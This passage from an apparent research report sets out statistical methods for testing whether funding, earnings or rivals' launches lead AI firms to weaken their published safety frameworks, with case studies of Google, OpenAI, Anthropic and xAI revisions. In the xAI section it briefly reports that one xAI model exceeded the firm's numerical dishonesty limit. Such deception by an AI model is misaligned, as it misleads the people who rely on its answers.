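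The shuffling has to reflect how the real dates arose. Donges and colleagues drew random dates separately for each country, so that a country with many floods and many epidemics would not create a false link. The equivalent here is to shuffle dates within each firm. Launches have also become more frequent. Andrews and Farboodi list seven dates for 2024 and 16 for 2025, so they kept the number of launches in each calendar year fixed in their own permutation test, which concerns bond yields.

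One firm's launch may hasten the next firm's, in which case the launch dates are not independent. Andrews and Farboodi's second test accounts for this by leaving the sequence of launches intact and shifting the whole series of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. A researcher could shift each firm's sequence of revisions along the calendar in the same way, which would preserve any bunching but make the test less sensitive. For the 15 days on either side of a launch, Andrews and Farboodi's p-value rose from 0.039 with shuffled dates to 0.080 with shifted yields.

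### The weekly chance of a revision

A count ignores everything that happened when firms were not revising. A hazard model uses those weeks too. The hazard is the probability that a firm revises its framework in a particular week, given what has happened up to then. A common version is

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × pressure + c × time since last revision,

where h is the hazard for one firm in one week. The variable "pressure" can be 1 in the weeks after a funding round and 0 otherwise, or it can be a graded score based on share prices. Because h is small, exp(b) is approximately the factor by which pressure multiplies the weekly chance of a revision. If b is 0.69, pressure doubles it.

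To fit the model, the researcher makes one row per firm per week, recording whether the firm revised its framework that week, the pressure, and the time since the last revision. Software then finds the values of a, b and c that make the observed sequence of revisions most probable. The researcher can replace a with a separate starting level for each firm, so that a firm that revises often is compared mainly with itself.

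The seven firms in Zhu's corpus that revised their frameworks did so 19 times over about 777 firm-weeks, counted from each firm's first framework to early September 2026. That is a weekly hazard of 2.4%, or one revision per firm every 41 weeks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks but no second labelled version. A count of revisions would leave these five firms out, but a hazard model can include their roughly 440 firm-weeks without a revision, which lowers the average hazard to 1.6%.

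The extra weeks do not make up for the shortage of revisions, as a hypothetical result shows. Suppose 117 of the 777 weeks were under pressure and contained five revisions, while the other 660 contained 14. The weekly hazards would be 4.3% and 2.1%, so pressure would appear to double the rate. But the logarithm of that ratio would have an approximate standard error of √(1/5 + 1/14) = 0.52, giving a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.7 to 5.6. The data would be compatible with pressure making revisions anywhere from somewhat rarer to five times as frequent.

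The model's advantage is that it can account for other influences on timing. A firm that has just rewritten its framework may soon publish corrections, and a firm whose last revision was eleven months ago may have an annual review coming up. A single linear term for the time since the last revision could not capture both effects, so a careful model would use separate terms for recent and distant revisions. But statisticians often recommend at least ten events for each influence in such a model. By that rule, 19 revisions would support at most one influence besides pressure.

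### Comparing firms over time

A panel is a data set that follows several firms over many periods. The standard panel event study uses it to ask how far a firm's outcome departs from its own usual level and from the industry's level at the time. In symbols,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ βₖ Dᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ.

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for firm i in quarter t, such as the percentage of its commitments that it weakened. The firm effect αᵢ accounts for anything constant about the firm, including how strict its framework was initially. The time effect λₜ accounts for anything that affected all the firms equally in that quarter. Dᵢₜₖ is 1 if quarter t is k quarters after the firm's pressure event and 0 otherwise, and βₖ is the estimated difference this makes to the outcome. εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

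With two firms and two quarters, the calculation requires only subtraction. Suppose a start-up weakens 5% of its commitments in the quarter before a cash shortage and 20% in the quarter after it. Over the same period, a firm with plenty of cash goes from 3% to 10%. The start-up's rate rose 15 points, but the other firm's rose 7 without a shortage, so the estimated effect of the shortage is 8 points.

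This estimate is correct only if the two firms would have changed by the same amount without the shortage, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the firms moved together in earlier quarters. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that if the assumption holds, the estimated effects before the event should equal zero. The estimate for the quarter just before the event, β₋₁, is usually set to zero as the baseline. If the estimates from three quarters before the event to one quarter after it were −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 points, the rise after the event would continue an earlier trend. Estimates of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 8 would be consistent with the event having an effect.

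The check can also fail when pressure has a real effect. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) lists a second assumption, that nobody reacts before the event. A firm that loosens its framework when it sees a cash shortage coming would violate this assumption. The early estimates would then not be zero, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the firm was on a different path anyway. The researcher could reduce this problem by dating the event from the quarter when the firm's cash fell below a fixed level, if accounts or leaks show when that happened.

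The ordinary regression can even show a trend before the event when none exists. This can happen when firms experience their events at different times and respond by different amounts. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) examines this problem, and the guide to a statistical package, *{did2s}* (2021), demonstrates it with simulated data that had no difference in trends before the event. The ordinary regression appeared to show a difference, while a two-stage method came close to the true effects. Newer methods of this kind would suit AI firms better, since Anthropic and Microsoft are unlikely to respond equally to the same shortage.

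A tracker's own schedule can cause a similar problem. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows that false early trends can arise when every unit's event comes a fixed time after the unit joined the panel. Suppose a tracker always began following a firm one year before its listing, and firms wrote more cautiously the longer someone watched them. The effect of being watched would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the approaching listing. Following every firm from its first framework avoids the fixed interval.

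Time effects also remove part of what critics want to measure. If a DeepSeek launch puts equal pressure on all the firms in the panel, λₜ absorbs its effect and the regression cannot estimate it. The design can measure only the effects of differences in pressure, such as when a launch hurts one firm more than another or a single firm runs short of cash. It is therefore better suited to testing claims about money than claims about a race that affects all firms.

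The panel is also small, with about 60 firm-quarters from seven firms, and the 19 revisions fall in only 17 of those quarters. A regression with seven firm effects, a dozen time effects and five estimates around the event would estimate about two dozen parameters from 60 observations, most of which have no revision. With so few firms, the usual standard errors would be unreliable, and a permutation test of the event dates would be a safer way to judge the result.

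### Why 19 revisions are fewer than they seem

Anthropic made eight of the 19 revisions. If it both raised money often and revised often, that alone could create a false link between fundraising and revisions across the industry. Shuffling dates within each firm removes that link, but the result would still depend heavily on Anthropic.

Anthropic's five revisions in 2026 were also only 27 to 43 days apart, so a single funding round could fall in the 30-day windows of two of them. Donges and colleagues warn that the binomial formula requires events spaced much more widely than the window, and recommend simulation otherwise. If the five revisions were really one rewrite and its corrections, the effective number of revisions would fall from 19 to 15. Significance would then require six coincidences with funding rounds, and the power to detect a doubled share would fall from 35% to 29%.

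Some kinds of pressure can be tested on far fewer revisions. Only six revisions come from firms that were publicly listed, or had a listed parent, throughout: three from Google DeepMind and one each from Meta, Microsoft and Naver. If each firm had one bad earnings surprise a year, 8% of random dates would fall within the 30 days after a surprise. Three of the six revisions would have to fall in that window for the result to be statistically significant. If revisions were actually twice as likely as random dates to fall there, the test would detect it only about 5% of the time.

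All twelve revisions that Zhu traced in full for the main analysis weakened at least one commitment, as did the extra Anthropic revision traced as a check. A revision made after a funding round will almost certainly weaken something, but it would probably have done so after a quiet month too. Testing whether firms weaken at least one commitment after financial pressure is therefore close to testing when they revise their frameworks.

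A better outcome measure is the share of earlier commitments that each revision weakened. The researcher can rank the twelve traced revisions on this measure and test whether those made under financial pressure rank higher. With a chance share of 15%, about two of the twelve would follow a funding round. There are 66 ways to choose two revisions from twelve, so only the three highest-ranking pairs would be significant at the 5% level (3/66 = 4.5%). Each of these pairs combines Anthropic's version 3.0 with OpenAI's revision, Naver's revision or Anthropic's 2024 revision, so the result could be significant only if version 3.0 counted as made under pressure.

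Switching from revisions to individual commitments would seem to solve the shortage, because the earlier versions contained 536 of them. But the commitments in one revision are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between their fates and m is the average number of commitments in each revision, the effective number of observations is roughly

536 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is about 45, and the differences between Zhu's revisions imply a ρ of about 0.3. The sample therefore provides about as much information as 38 independent commitments would.

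### How many revisions would be enough

If there are two funding rounds a year, a study would need about 50 independent revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the share of revisions that follow a round, and about 80 to detect a doubling in the rate at which firms revise after one. If there are twelve rival launches a year, it would need about 70 to have the same chance of detecting a doubled rate of revision after a launch.

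Firms made eight of the 19 revisions in 2025 and ten more between January and July 2026. At 12 to 15 revisions a year, the total would reach 50 in two to three years and 80 in four to five. The study would need more than that if one firm continued to produce two-fifths of the revisions, many of them weeks apart. The corpus is already out of date. In September 2026, Google raised the required security level for three dangerous capabilities and added tiers below some of its main thresholds, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. OpenAI's rewrite, which Constantin reported in August, should add another revision.

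Including smaller edits would be a faster way to enlarge the sample. Zhu lists 14 of them: nine files that firms replaced without changing the version label, three updates to Anthropic's compliance framework, and one update to each of two other companion documents. Adding these would raise the total from 19 to 33. If financial pressure affected them as strongly as it affects the main revisions, the power to detect a doubled share would rise from 35% to 57%.

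The 14 extra edits probably would not respond to financial pressure. Only one of the nine replaced files contained a material change, and a firm has no financial reason to correct a surname in one week rather than another. If the extra edits occurred at random and only the original 19 responded to pressure, statistical power would fall to about 25%, lower than with the original 19 alone.

Smaller edits are also hard to date. Zhu recovered several of the replaced files from the Internet Archive, which shows when it saved a page, not necessarily when the firm changed it. Anthropic has also withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders have only the company's own description of what changed. Watchtower's log or the terms of service that Open Terms Archive monitors would supply many more edits, but a change to an advertising rule is poor evidence about promises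 on biological weapons. Pooling edits makes sense only if a coder who does not know the firm's finances has judged them material, and if the main revisions are also analysed separately.

### Choosing the test in advance

A researcher who wants a significant result has many chances to find one. The five signals of financial pressure can each be paired with windows of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, which makes 20 tests. If pressure had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be

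1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The real probability would be lower because the windows overlap, but still well above 5%. The researcher could also include or leave out Naver, count mixed changes differently, or start each window when news of a funding round leaks instead of when the money arrives. None of these choices is dishonest in itself, and a researcher could sincerely defend each one even after seeing which gave the clearest pattern.

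Andrews and Farboodi also sort their launches by whether Metaculus, a prediction website, showed forecasts of general AI moving earlier or later around the launch date. Forecasts moved earlier around 17 of the 30 launches. A researcher might reasonably count only launches like these, since only impressive launches should frighten competitors. At the same proportion, twelve launches a year would become about seven, and the share expected by chance in a 30-day window would fall from 63% to 43%. Counting fewer launches could make the test more sensitive, but it could also give a researcher whose first test found nothing a second chance to find a result.

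The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each result must have a p-value below 0.25%. For funding rounds, the number of coincidences needed would rise from seven to nine out of 19, and the power to detect a doubled share would drop from 35% to 9%. Testing everything and correcting for it is therefore impractical with so few revisions.

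Less severe corrections exist for tests that overlap. Andrews and Farboodi examined bonds of many maturities, whose yields tend to move together. They compared the largest and smallest effects across all the bonds with the largest and smallest in each shuffled history. The corrected p-value was 0.039 for the 15 trading days on either side of a launch and 0.132 for 30. They add that doubling the smaller value gives a single answer for both windows, 0.078. The result is therefore significant only if the shorter window is reported alone.

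Donges and colleagues tested 25 time windows, from zero to 24 months. Floods and epidemics coincided more often than chance would predict at windows of up to three months, and again at roughly nine to thirteen months. The researchers argued that a Bonferroni correction did not suit their case and used simulations to check that so many significant windows were unlikely to arise by chance. This check does not rule out a shared cause. They point out that floods and epidemics both cluster in rainy seasons, so successive rainy seasons could produce the link at one year.

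A result can also depend on coding decisions. Zhu tested whether firms that described their revisions in prose left more changes unmentioned than firms that published itemised lists. Treating every change as independent gave a p-value of 0.041 under the earlier codes and 0.10 after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries. Zhu had chosen a stricter test as the main one. It considered all 56 ways of dividing the eight revisions between the two groups, and its p-value rose from 0.071 to 0.13. Zhu reported results under both sets of codes, so readers can see that the difference was never well established.

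Advance registration prevents most of these problems. Before looking for a pattern, the researcher deposits a dated plan with a public registry. The plan names one main test and specifies:

- the source of the pressure events and the rule for dating them
- the window and whether its last day counts
- the firms and documents included
- the measure of weakening and the treatment of mixed and added commitments
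- the permutation test, with the number of shuffles
- the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect.

The researcher can still run other analyses but has to label them as exploratory. With a single main test at the 5% level, the risk of a false main finding stays at 5%, however many other patterns the researcher finds later. Registration does not fix low power or a badly chosen measure.

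It also offers limited protection for the revisions that have already happened. Their dates are public, and anyone designing the study probably knows that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. A researcher could unconsciously choose a window that suits that case. Having someone else list the pressure events without seeing the revision dates would partly address this. It would be better to develop the test on existing revisions and run it only on later ones. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page still showed version 3.4, from July, as current, so the next version will be the company's first since its listing. A plan registered before that version appears could treat it as new evidence.

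## Whether other causes can be ruled out

Even if a larger data set showed that weakened commitments often follow financial pressure, a third factor might cause both. The timing of four episodes between February 2025 and June 2026 is consistent with financial pressure, but also with several other explanations.

### How false links arise

The most obvious confounder is a firm's own model launches. In the 72 invented firm-quarters discussed earlier, weakening was twice as common under pressure. The researcher now separates the quarters in which the firm launched a model from those in which it didn't.

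| | Pressured quarters with a weakening | Calm quarters with a weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launched a model | 7 of 14 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| No launch | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All quarters | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Training a model uses up cash, so launches are more common in the pressured quarters. Releasing a model also gives staff a reason to edit the framework, and the additional launches alone produce the doubled rate of edits. Pressure makes no difference to that rate among quarters with a launch or among quarters without one.

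A firm may also weaken its commitments because its model is approaching a danger threshold. The most capable models cost the most to train, and their test results are the most likely to expose flaws in old thresholds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if firms downgraded particular risks just as their systems approached them. Critics might object that this is the pressure they mean, because a rule starts to reduce sales only when a model nears the threshold. Gallagher complains that commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a model. Comparing only models equally close to a threshold would remove the effect of that conflict from the results. This is reasonable in a study of cash shortages but not in a study of commercial pressure in general.

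Deadlines make many firms publish at once. By Zhu's dates, seven firms published a framework or a draft of one between 3 and 11 February 2025. The Seoul commitments had set the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February as the deadline. Large technology companies have also just reported their results by early February. Microsoft's shares dropped on weak cloud revenue (Oreskovic, 2025, *Google whiffed on cloud*), and the company published its first framework the following week, on 8 February. A study that counted every framework published soon after bad results would include Microsoft's, although the summit is enough to explain its timing.

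The law can also loosen a commitment directly. According to Zhu, when Microsoft reduced how often it must discuss improvements to its framework, it wrote in its change log that the new interval would "align with regulatory obligations". OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and, according to Stan, submitted confidential listing papers in the fortnight before 11 June. A tracker that counted companion documents would record this one close to a financial event, even though OpenAI wrote it in response to new laws.

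Governments can use money to press a firm to loosen a promise. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk" unless the company dropped limits on military use of its models. The threat was both political and financial pressure, so a researcher has to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

Over several years, a firm's growth can make its funding and policy revisions look linked even if neither affects the other, because a growing firm needs more money and hires more people to write policy. Anthropic revised its framework once in 2024, twice in 2025 and five times between February and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, its funding rounds grew from $3.5 billion in March 2025 to $30 billion in February 2026. Measuring the share of commitments weakened in each revision, instead of the number of revisions, reduces this problem.

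### When the order of events misleads

A looser policy may also help a firm raise money, which would reverse the direction of causation. Investors do set conditions on how an AI firm operates. Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* reported in March 2025 that $30 billion of SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year. An investor could also ask for a looser safety framework, although Reuters mentioned no such condition.

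A firm that loosened its framework to attract investors would probably do so shortly before a funding round, and so would a firm that loosened it because cash was short. A researcher could separate the two causes by looking at firms that raised money while they still had plenty. If those firms also loosened their frameworks beforehand, a shortage would not be the reason. Seeking investment could also lead a firm to strengthen its framework, to reassure investors who worry about lawsuits.

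Another difficulty is that firms draft revisions long before they publish them. Let g be the number of days from the announcement of a funding round to the revision, l the number of days before the announcement that the firm began to feel short of money, and d the number of days it spent drafting. The shortage can have started the revision only if

d < g + l.

OpenAI published its framework 15 days after announcing its funding round on 31 March 2025. *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports* (Pardesi, 2025) noted that the talks had been public since January, so OpenAI had been looking for money for at least 59 days before the announcement. If it began drafting the framework less than 74 days before publication, it was already looking for money when it started.

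Anthropic's version 3.0 came 12 days after its funding announcement in February 2026, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change about a year earlier. Financial pressure could have started the revision only if Anthropic had felt the need for that money almost a year ahead. That is possible for a start-up that raises money repeatedly, but if such long delays are allowed, financial pressure could explain a change on almost any date. Pressure might instead have hastened publication or changed the final wording, but the publication date isn't enough to establish either.

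### Google in February 2025

On Tuesday 4 February 2025, Google published version 2.0 of its safety framework, removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, and reported disappointing results. Both policy changes came before the results. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) appeared at 9:15 a.m. New York time, and Google's blog post on its AI Principles came shortly before the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, then fell by about 8% in after-hours trading.

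Investors' reaction therefore cannot have caused either change. But the quarter had ended on 31 December, so Alphabet's managers had probably known for weeks that Google Cloud had grown by 30%, less than the 33% analysts expected. They also knew they would announce $75 billion of capital spending, far more than analysts had forecast, as Teng (2025) reported.

The event would count as good news on the usual earnings measure. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock plunges on revenue miss and high AI spending* (2025) reports earnings of $2.15 a share, against an expected $2.13, and revenue of $96.47 billion, 0.1% below the forecast. A study based on earnings surprises would therefore record less pressure on Google that day, while one based on the share price would record more.

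It is also doubtful that Google weakened its framework. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mainly describes additions: a recommended security level for each danger threshold, an approach to models that might deceive their operators, and a stricter release procedure. Staff must now write a safety case arguing that the risks are acceptably low, and a governance body must approve it before general release. These are the firm's own descriptions, and Zhu did not trace this revision, so there is no published count of what it strengthened and weakened.

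The summit helps to explain the framework's date, but it did not oblige Google to publish it. The UK government had asked firms to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", and Google had published its first version in May 2024. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, told Semafor that the evaluations had to change because new models could gain abilities by reasoning for longer when in use and because AI agents were about to arrive.

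Google's AI Principles clearly became weaker. An archived copy shows that on 30 January they still listed weapons and surveillance among the applications Google would not pursue (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google's *Responsible AI* cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing would fit a wish to please the new government, hopes of defence contracts, or a sincere change of view about national security.

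Money is therefore a more plausible motive for the change to the principles than for the new framework. A study limited to safety frameworks would leave out the weakened principles, and it might count version 2.0 as a weakening because almost every revision Zhu traced weakened something.

### OpenAI in April 2025

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The press reports talks on a funding round of up to $40 billion |
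| 31 March | OpenAI announces the round |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 |
| 15 April | OpenAI publishes version 2 of its Preparedness Framework |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |
| Mid-April | SoftBank is due to pay the first $10 billion |
| December | SoftBank is due to pay another $30 billion if OpenAI has become a for-profit company |

Goldman and Kahn's article implies that GPT-4.1 came out on 15 April, but OpenAI released it the day before.

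These dates don't show whether OpenAI was under financial pressure when it published the framework. If the months before a payment count as pressured and the months after it as calm, the answer depends on which day in mid-April the money arrived. The first payment would not have ended the pressure, because SoftBank would cut its total investment to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to convert. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion without mentioning this condition, so a data set built from company announcements would show the pressure as over.

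The firm's own launches fit the timing at least as well, since OpenAI published Version 2 between two of them. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but Version 2 allows the release of a High-capability model with sufficient safeguards. Version 2 also says that a model adapted from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu found no mention of this rule in the change log. The rule saves work every time OpenAI adapts a model, which would suit a firm that wants to release products quickly, but it could also reflect experience that such adaptations rarely make a model more dangerous.

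OpenAI attributed the revision to what it had learned from testing and from outside experts. It would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It removed persuasion, such as the use of a model to produce political propaganda, from the framework and left it to usage rules and monitoring. Oren Etzioni was responding to this change when he made his remark about chasing revenues. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn do not name, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

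Competition could also explain the revision. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 three weeks earlier, and the new framework had a clause on rivals' releases. The Decoder noted that the revision also followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. Firms and their critics could agree that OpenAI was in a hurry and still disagree about whether rivals, investors or faster testing tools explain the shorter reviews.

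### Anthropic in February 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 12 February | Anthropic announces its $30 billion round, and Google updates Deep Think |
| 19 February | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 24 February | The Pentagon gives Anthropic an ultimatum, and Anthropic publishes version 3.0 |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei rejects the Pentagon's demand |
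| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) records that TIME broke the news of the revised policy at 3 p.m. New York time that day. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the military's needs.

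*A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a disagreement of several weeks over usage restrictions, with Anthropic concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The promise to pause development was not part of that dispute, so the coincidence in timing does not show that Anthropic gave in to the government. Two days later, Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026), and by the afternoon of 27 February Trump had issued his order, according to TechSpot.

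Anthropic therefore kept the commitment that was under direct attack and dropped one that the Pentagon had not asked it to drop. This counts against government pressure as a simple explanation. It also shows that a serious commercial threat doesn't always make a firm retreat, although this threat was milder than it might have been. Fortune judged that Anthropic could afford to lose a defence contract but faced broader risks to its business. Anthropic may also have timed a long-planned revision for a day when the Pentagon would dominate the news, but the dates don't show whether the timing was deliberate or coincidental.

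A shortage of cash explains the timing poorly, because Anthropic had just secured $30 billion. A study that treated the months after a funding round as a time of low financial pressure would therefore place the most extensive weakening in Zhu's data in a low-pressure period. Reverse causation, in which the policy change affected the funding, fits only in a modified form, because the investors had agreed to the round before the new policy appeared. They might have known the change was coming, or Anthropic might have wanted to wait until they had committed.

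Rivals' launches match the timing of the change, and Jared Kaplan referred to competitors when he explained it. But the promise to pause had been getting weaker since October 2024. Zhu shows that the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet the required safeguards. The October 2024 version allowed it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" with temporary measures. Version 3.0 continued a weakening that began 16 months earlier, so any single event in February 2026 is a less convincing explanation.

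### xAI in June 2026

xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed its shares in June 2026. xAI's new framework carries the date 30 June, the last day of that month, so the listing came before its publication, though perhaps not before the drafting. The revision weakened half of the earlier commitments, including the numerical limit on dishonesty.

Legal deadlines may explain the timing better. The previous version is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's act took effect. xAI changed the document's title then from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the act's own term. The June version came a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine providers. In the passage that Zhu quotes, the new text replaces the dishonesty limit and applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk". The EU's AI Act and Code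 of Practice use the term "systemic risk".

European law can explain the new vocabulary but not the removal of the numerical limit, because the Code calls for measurable risk tiers. The limit had also become awkward for xAI, because one of its models had exceeded it and another had only narrowly stayed within it. If xAI expected similar results from future models, it would have had a reason to remove the limit even without a stock market listing.

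The listing could have mattered because new shareholders wanted faster releases, or because securities lawyers advised against leaving a precise promise in a public document after a widely reported breach. Rivals' launches are another possible cause, as Stan reported new flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the fortnight before 11 June. xAI gave no explanation, so this case has the least evidence about motive.

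The table lists the explanations that fit each sequence and the evidence that would help to choose between them.

| Sequence | Explanations that fit the dates | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Summit, new kinds of model, government relations, defence sales, weak cloud growth known inside the firm | When staff began rewriting the principles, requests from the sales team, a commitment-by-commitment comparison of versions 1.0 and 2.0 |
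| OpenAI, April 2025 | Need for SoftBank's money, its own launches, rivals, flaws in the old categories | The day of the first payment, what investors saw of the draft, how o3 would have fared under the old rules |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals, impractical rules, preparation for a funding round, timing affected by the Pentagon dispute | Drafts from 2025, the papers sent to the board, any late change to the publication date |
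| xAI, June 2026 | SpaceX's listing, European law, models close to the limit, rivals | Lawyers' comments on drafts, honesty scores of unreleased models, whether drafting began before SpaceX bought xAI |

### Comparing firms and commitments

One way to test whether a law caused the revisions is to compare firms that face the same law but have different finances. If the law was the cause, it should have affected both groups. In the twelve revisions Zhu traced, firms weakened 78% of the existing commitments they materially changed before California's act took effect and 72% of those they changed afterwards, so the share did not rise overall.

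The published counts can be used to compare revisions made after the act took effect by firms it presumably covers. Weakenings made up 56 of 60 material changes at Anthropic (93%), 24 of 34 at xAI (71%), and 26 of 53 at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft combined (49%). A shared law cannot explain that gap on its own. But the difference between Anthropic and the three wealthy companies comes from a single revision, made when Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money, and xAI belonged to SpaceX by then. Anthropic also had stricter commitments to weaken.

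Another remedy is to compare costly commitments with cheap ones inside the same revision, since a need for money should mainly affect the costly ones. The estimate is

(costly under pressure − costly when calm) − (cheap under pressure − cheap when calm).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms weaken 30% of costly commitments under financial pressure and 18% without it, and that the figures for cheap commitments are 12% and 10%. The rate rises by 12 percentage points for costly commitments and by 2 for cheap ones. Subtracting the 2-point rise removes the effect of whatever made firms rewrite all their commitments, which leaves an estimated effect of financial pressure of 10 percentage points.

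The comparison needs counts instead of examples because Anthropic's version 3.0 removed both expensive and inexpensive promises. One was a promise to delete model weights in certain security situations, which could have destroyed a product worth billions. Another was a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which would have cost very little. Zhu has published the text of every traced commitment, so independent raters could score the cost of each one without knowing what happened to it.

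This method doesn't account for danger thresholds. A promise to pause at a threshold becomes expensive only when a model gets close to it, which is also when staff learn whether the promise makes sense. Costly commitments would then weaken more than cheap ones for reasons unrelated to the firm's finances.

### Placebo dates and unaffected outcomes

A placebo test repeats the analysis with events that cannot have had the supposed effect. The researcher might move every earnings date by 45 days, which puts it midway between two quarterly reports. If firms appear to weaken commitments after the false dates too, the method is detecting something other than earnings. The researcher could also use funding rounds at unrelated companies, such as biotech start-ups. If AI firms' revisions also follow those rounds, both may depend on the general state of financial markets.

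A rival's funding round would be a poor placebo, because it gives the rival more to spend and so puts pressure on the firm. Dates just before a real event are also risky choices for a placebo, because firms often see a cash shortage coming.

Placebo tests are as short of data as the main test. With 19 revisions, the main test would miss a real doubling two times in three, and a placebo test would miss a false doubling about as often. Finding no effect in a placebo test is therefore weak reassurance, although finding one would be a useful warning.

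Researchers can also keep the real dates and look at outcomes that money should not affect. By 13 February 2025, nine days after Alphabet's results, Google DeepMind had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname in its framework. If firms made many such corrections after bad financial news, the most likely explanation would be that they were editing all their documents more often at those times.

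Spelling corrections are an imperfect control because they tend to follow a major revision, so their timing may depend on it. Changes to documents such as accessibility statements would be a better control. Comparing weakened commitments with strengthened ones would also help. If both increased equally after a funding round, the round would seem more likely to have prompted a general rewrite than to have caused firms to weaken their commitments.

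### Shocks from outside the industry

The most convincing evidence would come from a financial shock that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose a slump in another part of the economy raises the share of AI start-ups with less than a year of cash from 20% to 50%, and the share that weaken a commitment in a given quarter rises from 10% to 16%. If the slump affects commitments only by making cash scarce, the effect of a shortage is

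(16 − 10) / (50 − 20) = 0.2,

or 20 percentage points. Neither a firm's own launch nor its distance from a danger threshold can have caused the slump, so those confounders lose most of their force.

The condition in that calculation is hard to meet. A war would be a bad choice of shock because it can increase military demand for AI while frightening investors. A recession might lead politicians to relax regulation. Such shocks are also rare and affect every start-up at once, so a dozen affected firms would provide much less evidence than a dozen independent tests.

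A problem at one firm's backer would be more informative. SoftBank planned to borrow the first $10 billion of its 2025 investment from Mizuho Bank and other lenders, and the analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that SoftBank might not have the capital OpenAI needed. If a rise in Japanese interest rates had made that loan harder to get, OpenAI would have faced more financial pressure than Anthropic for a reason unrelated to either firm's models. A researcher could then compare the two firms' next revisions. That would be only one case, but its cause would be much clearer than in any of the four sequences.

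### Why adjusting for launches can hide the effect

The table of invented quarters seemed to show that launches explained the whole link between pressure and weakening. The same numbers support the opposite conclusion if pressure made the firms launch early. Firms launched models in 14 of the 24 pressured quarters, but in only one calm quarter in six. At the calm rate, the pressured quarters would have had four launches. With weakenings in half of the launch quarters and a tenth of the others, the expected total would be

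4 × 50% + 20 × 10% = 4.

The actual total was 8 weakenings, so pressure would have caused half of them, all by bringing launches forward. A researcher who compared only quarters that had launches would report no effect.

In this case the launch is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. A firm short of money could realistically hurry to release a model, find that the framework would delay the release, and loosen the framework. The reported rush to test OpenAI's o3 would fit the beginning of that sequence.

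Adjusting for launches can also introduce a new error. A firm may launch only strong new models in calm periods but launch weaker ones under pressure. Staff have good reasons to rewrite thresholds for strong models, and those rewrites could cancel out the effect of pressure when launches in the two periods are compared.

Launches could be confounders or mediators, and the data would look the same either way, so the researcher needs to know when the firm decided on the launch date. The researcher can safely adjust for facts settled before the pressure began, such as when training of the current model started or the release date the firm had originally planned. Outsiders seldom know these dates, so a study should report its estimate both with and without adjusting for launches. The unadjusted estimate includes any effect that works through hurried launches, but also any false link that the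 launches create.

### What internal records could add

Drafts would directly address the problem of anticipation by showing when the wording was weakened. If the weaker wording appeared in a draft from before the firm ran short of money, the shortage cannot have caused it. If it appeared a week after a difficult meeting with investors, the financial explanation would be much stronger. Comments on the drafts could also show whether researchers, lawyers or sales staff had asked for the change.

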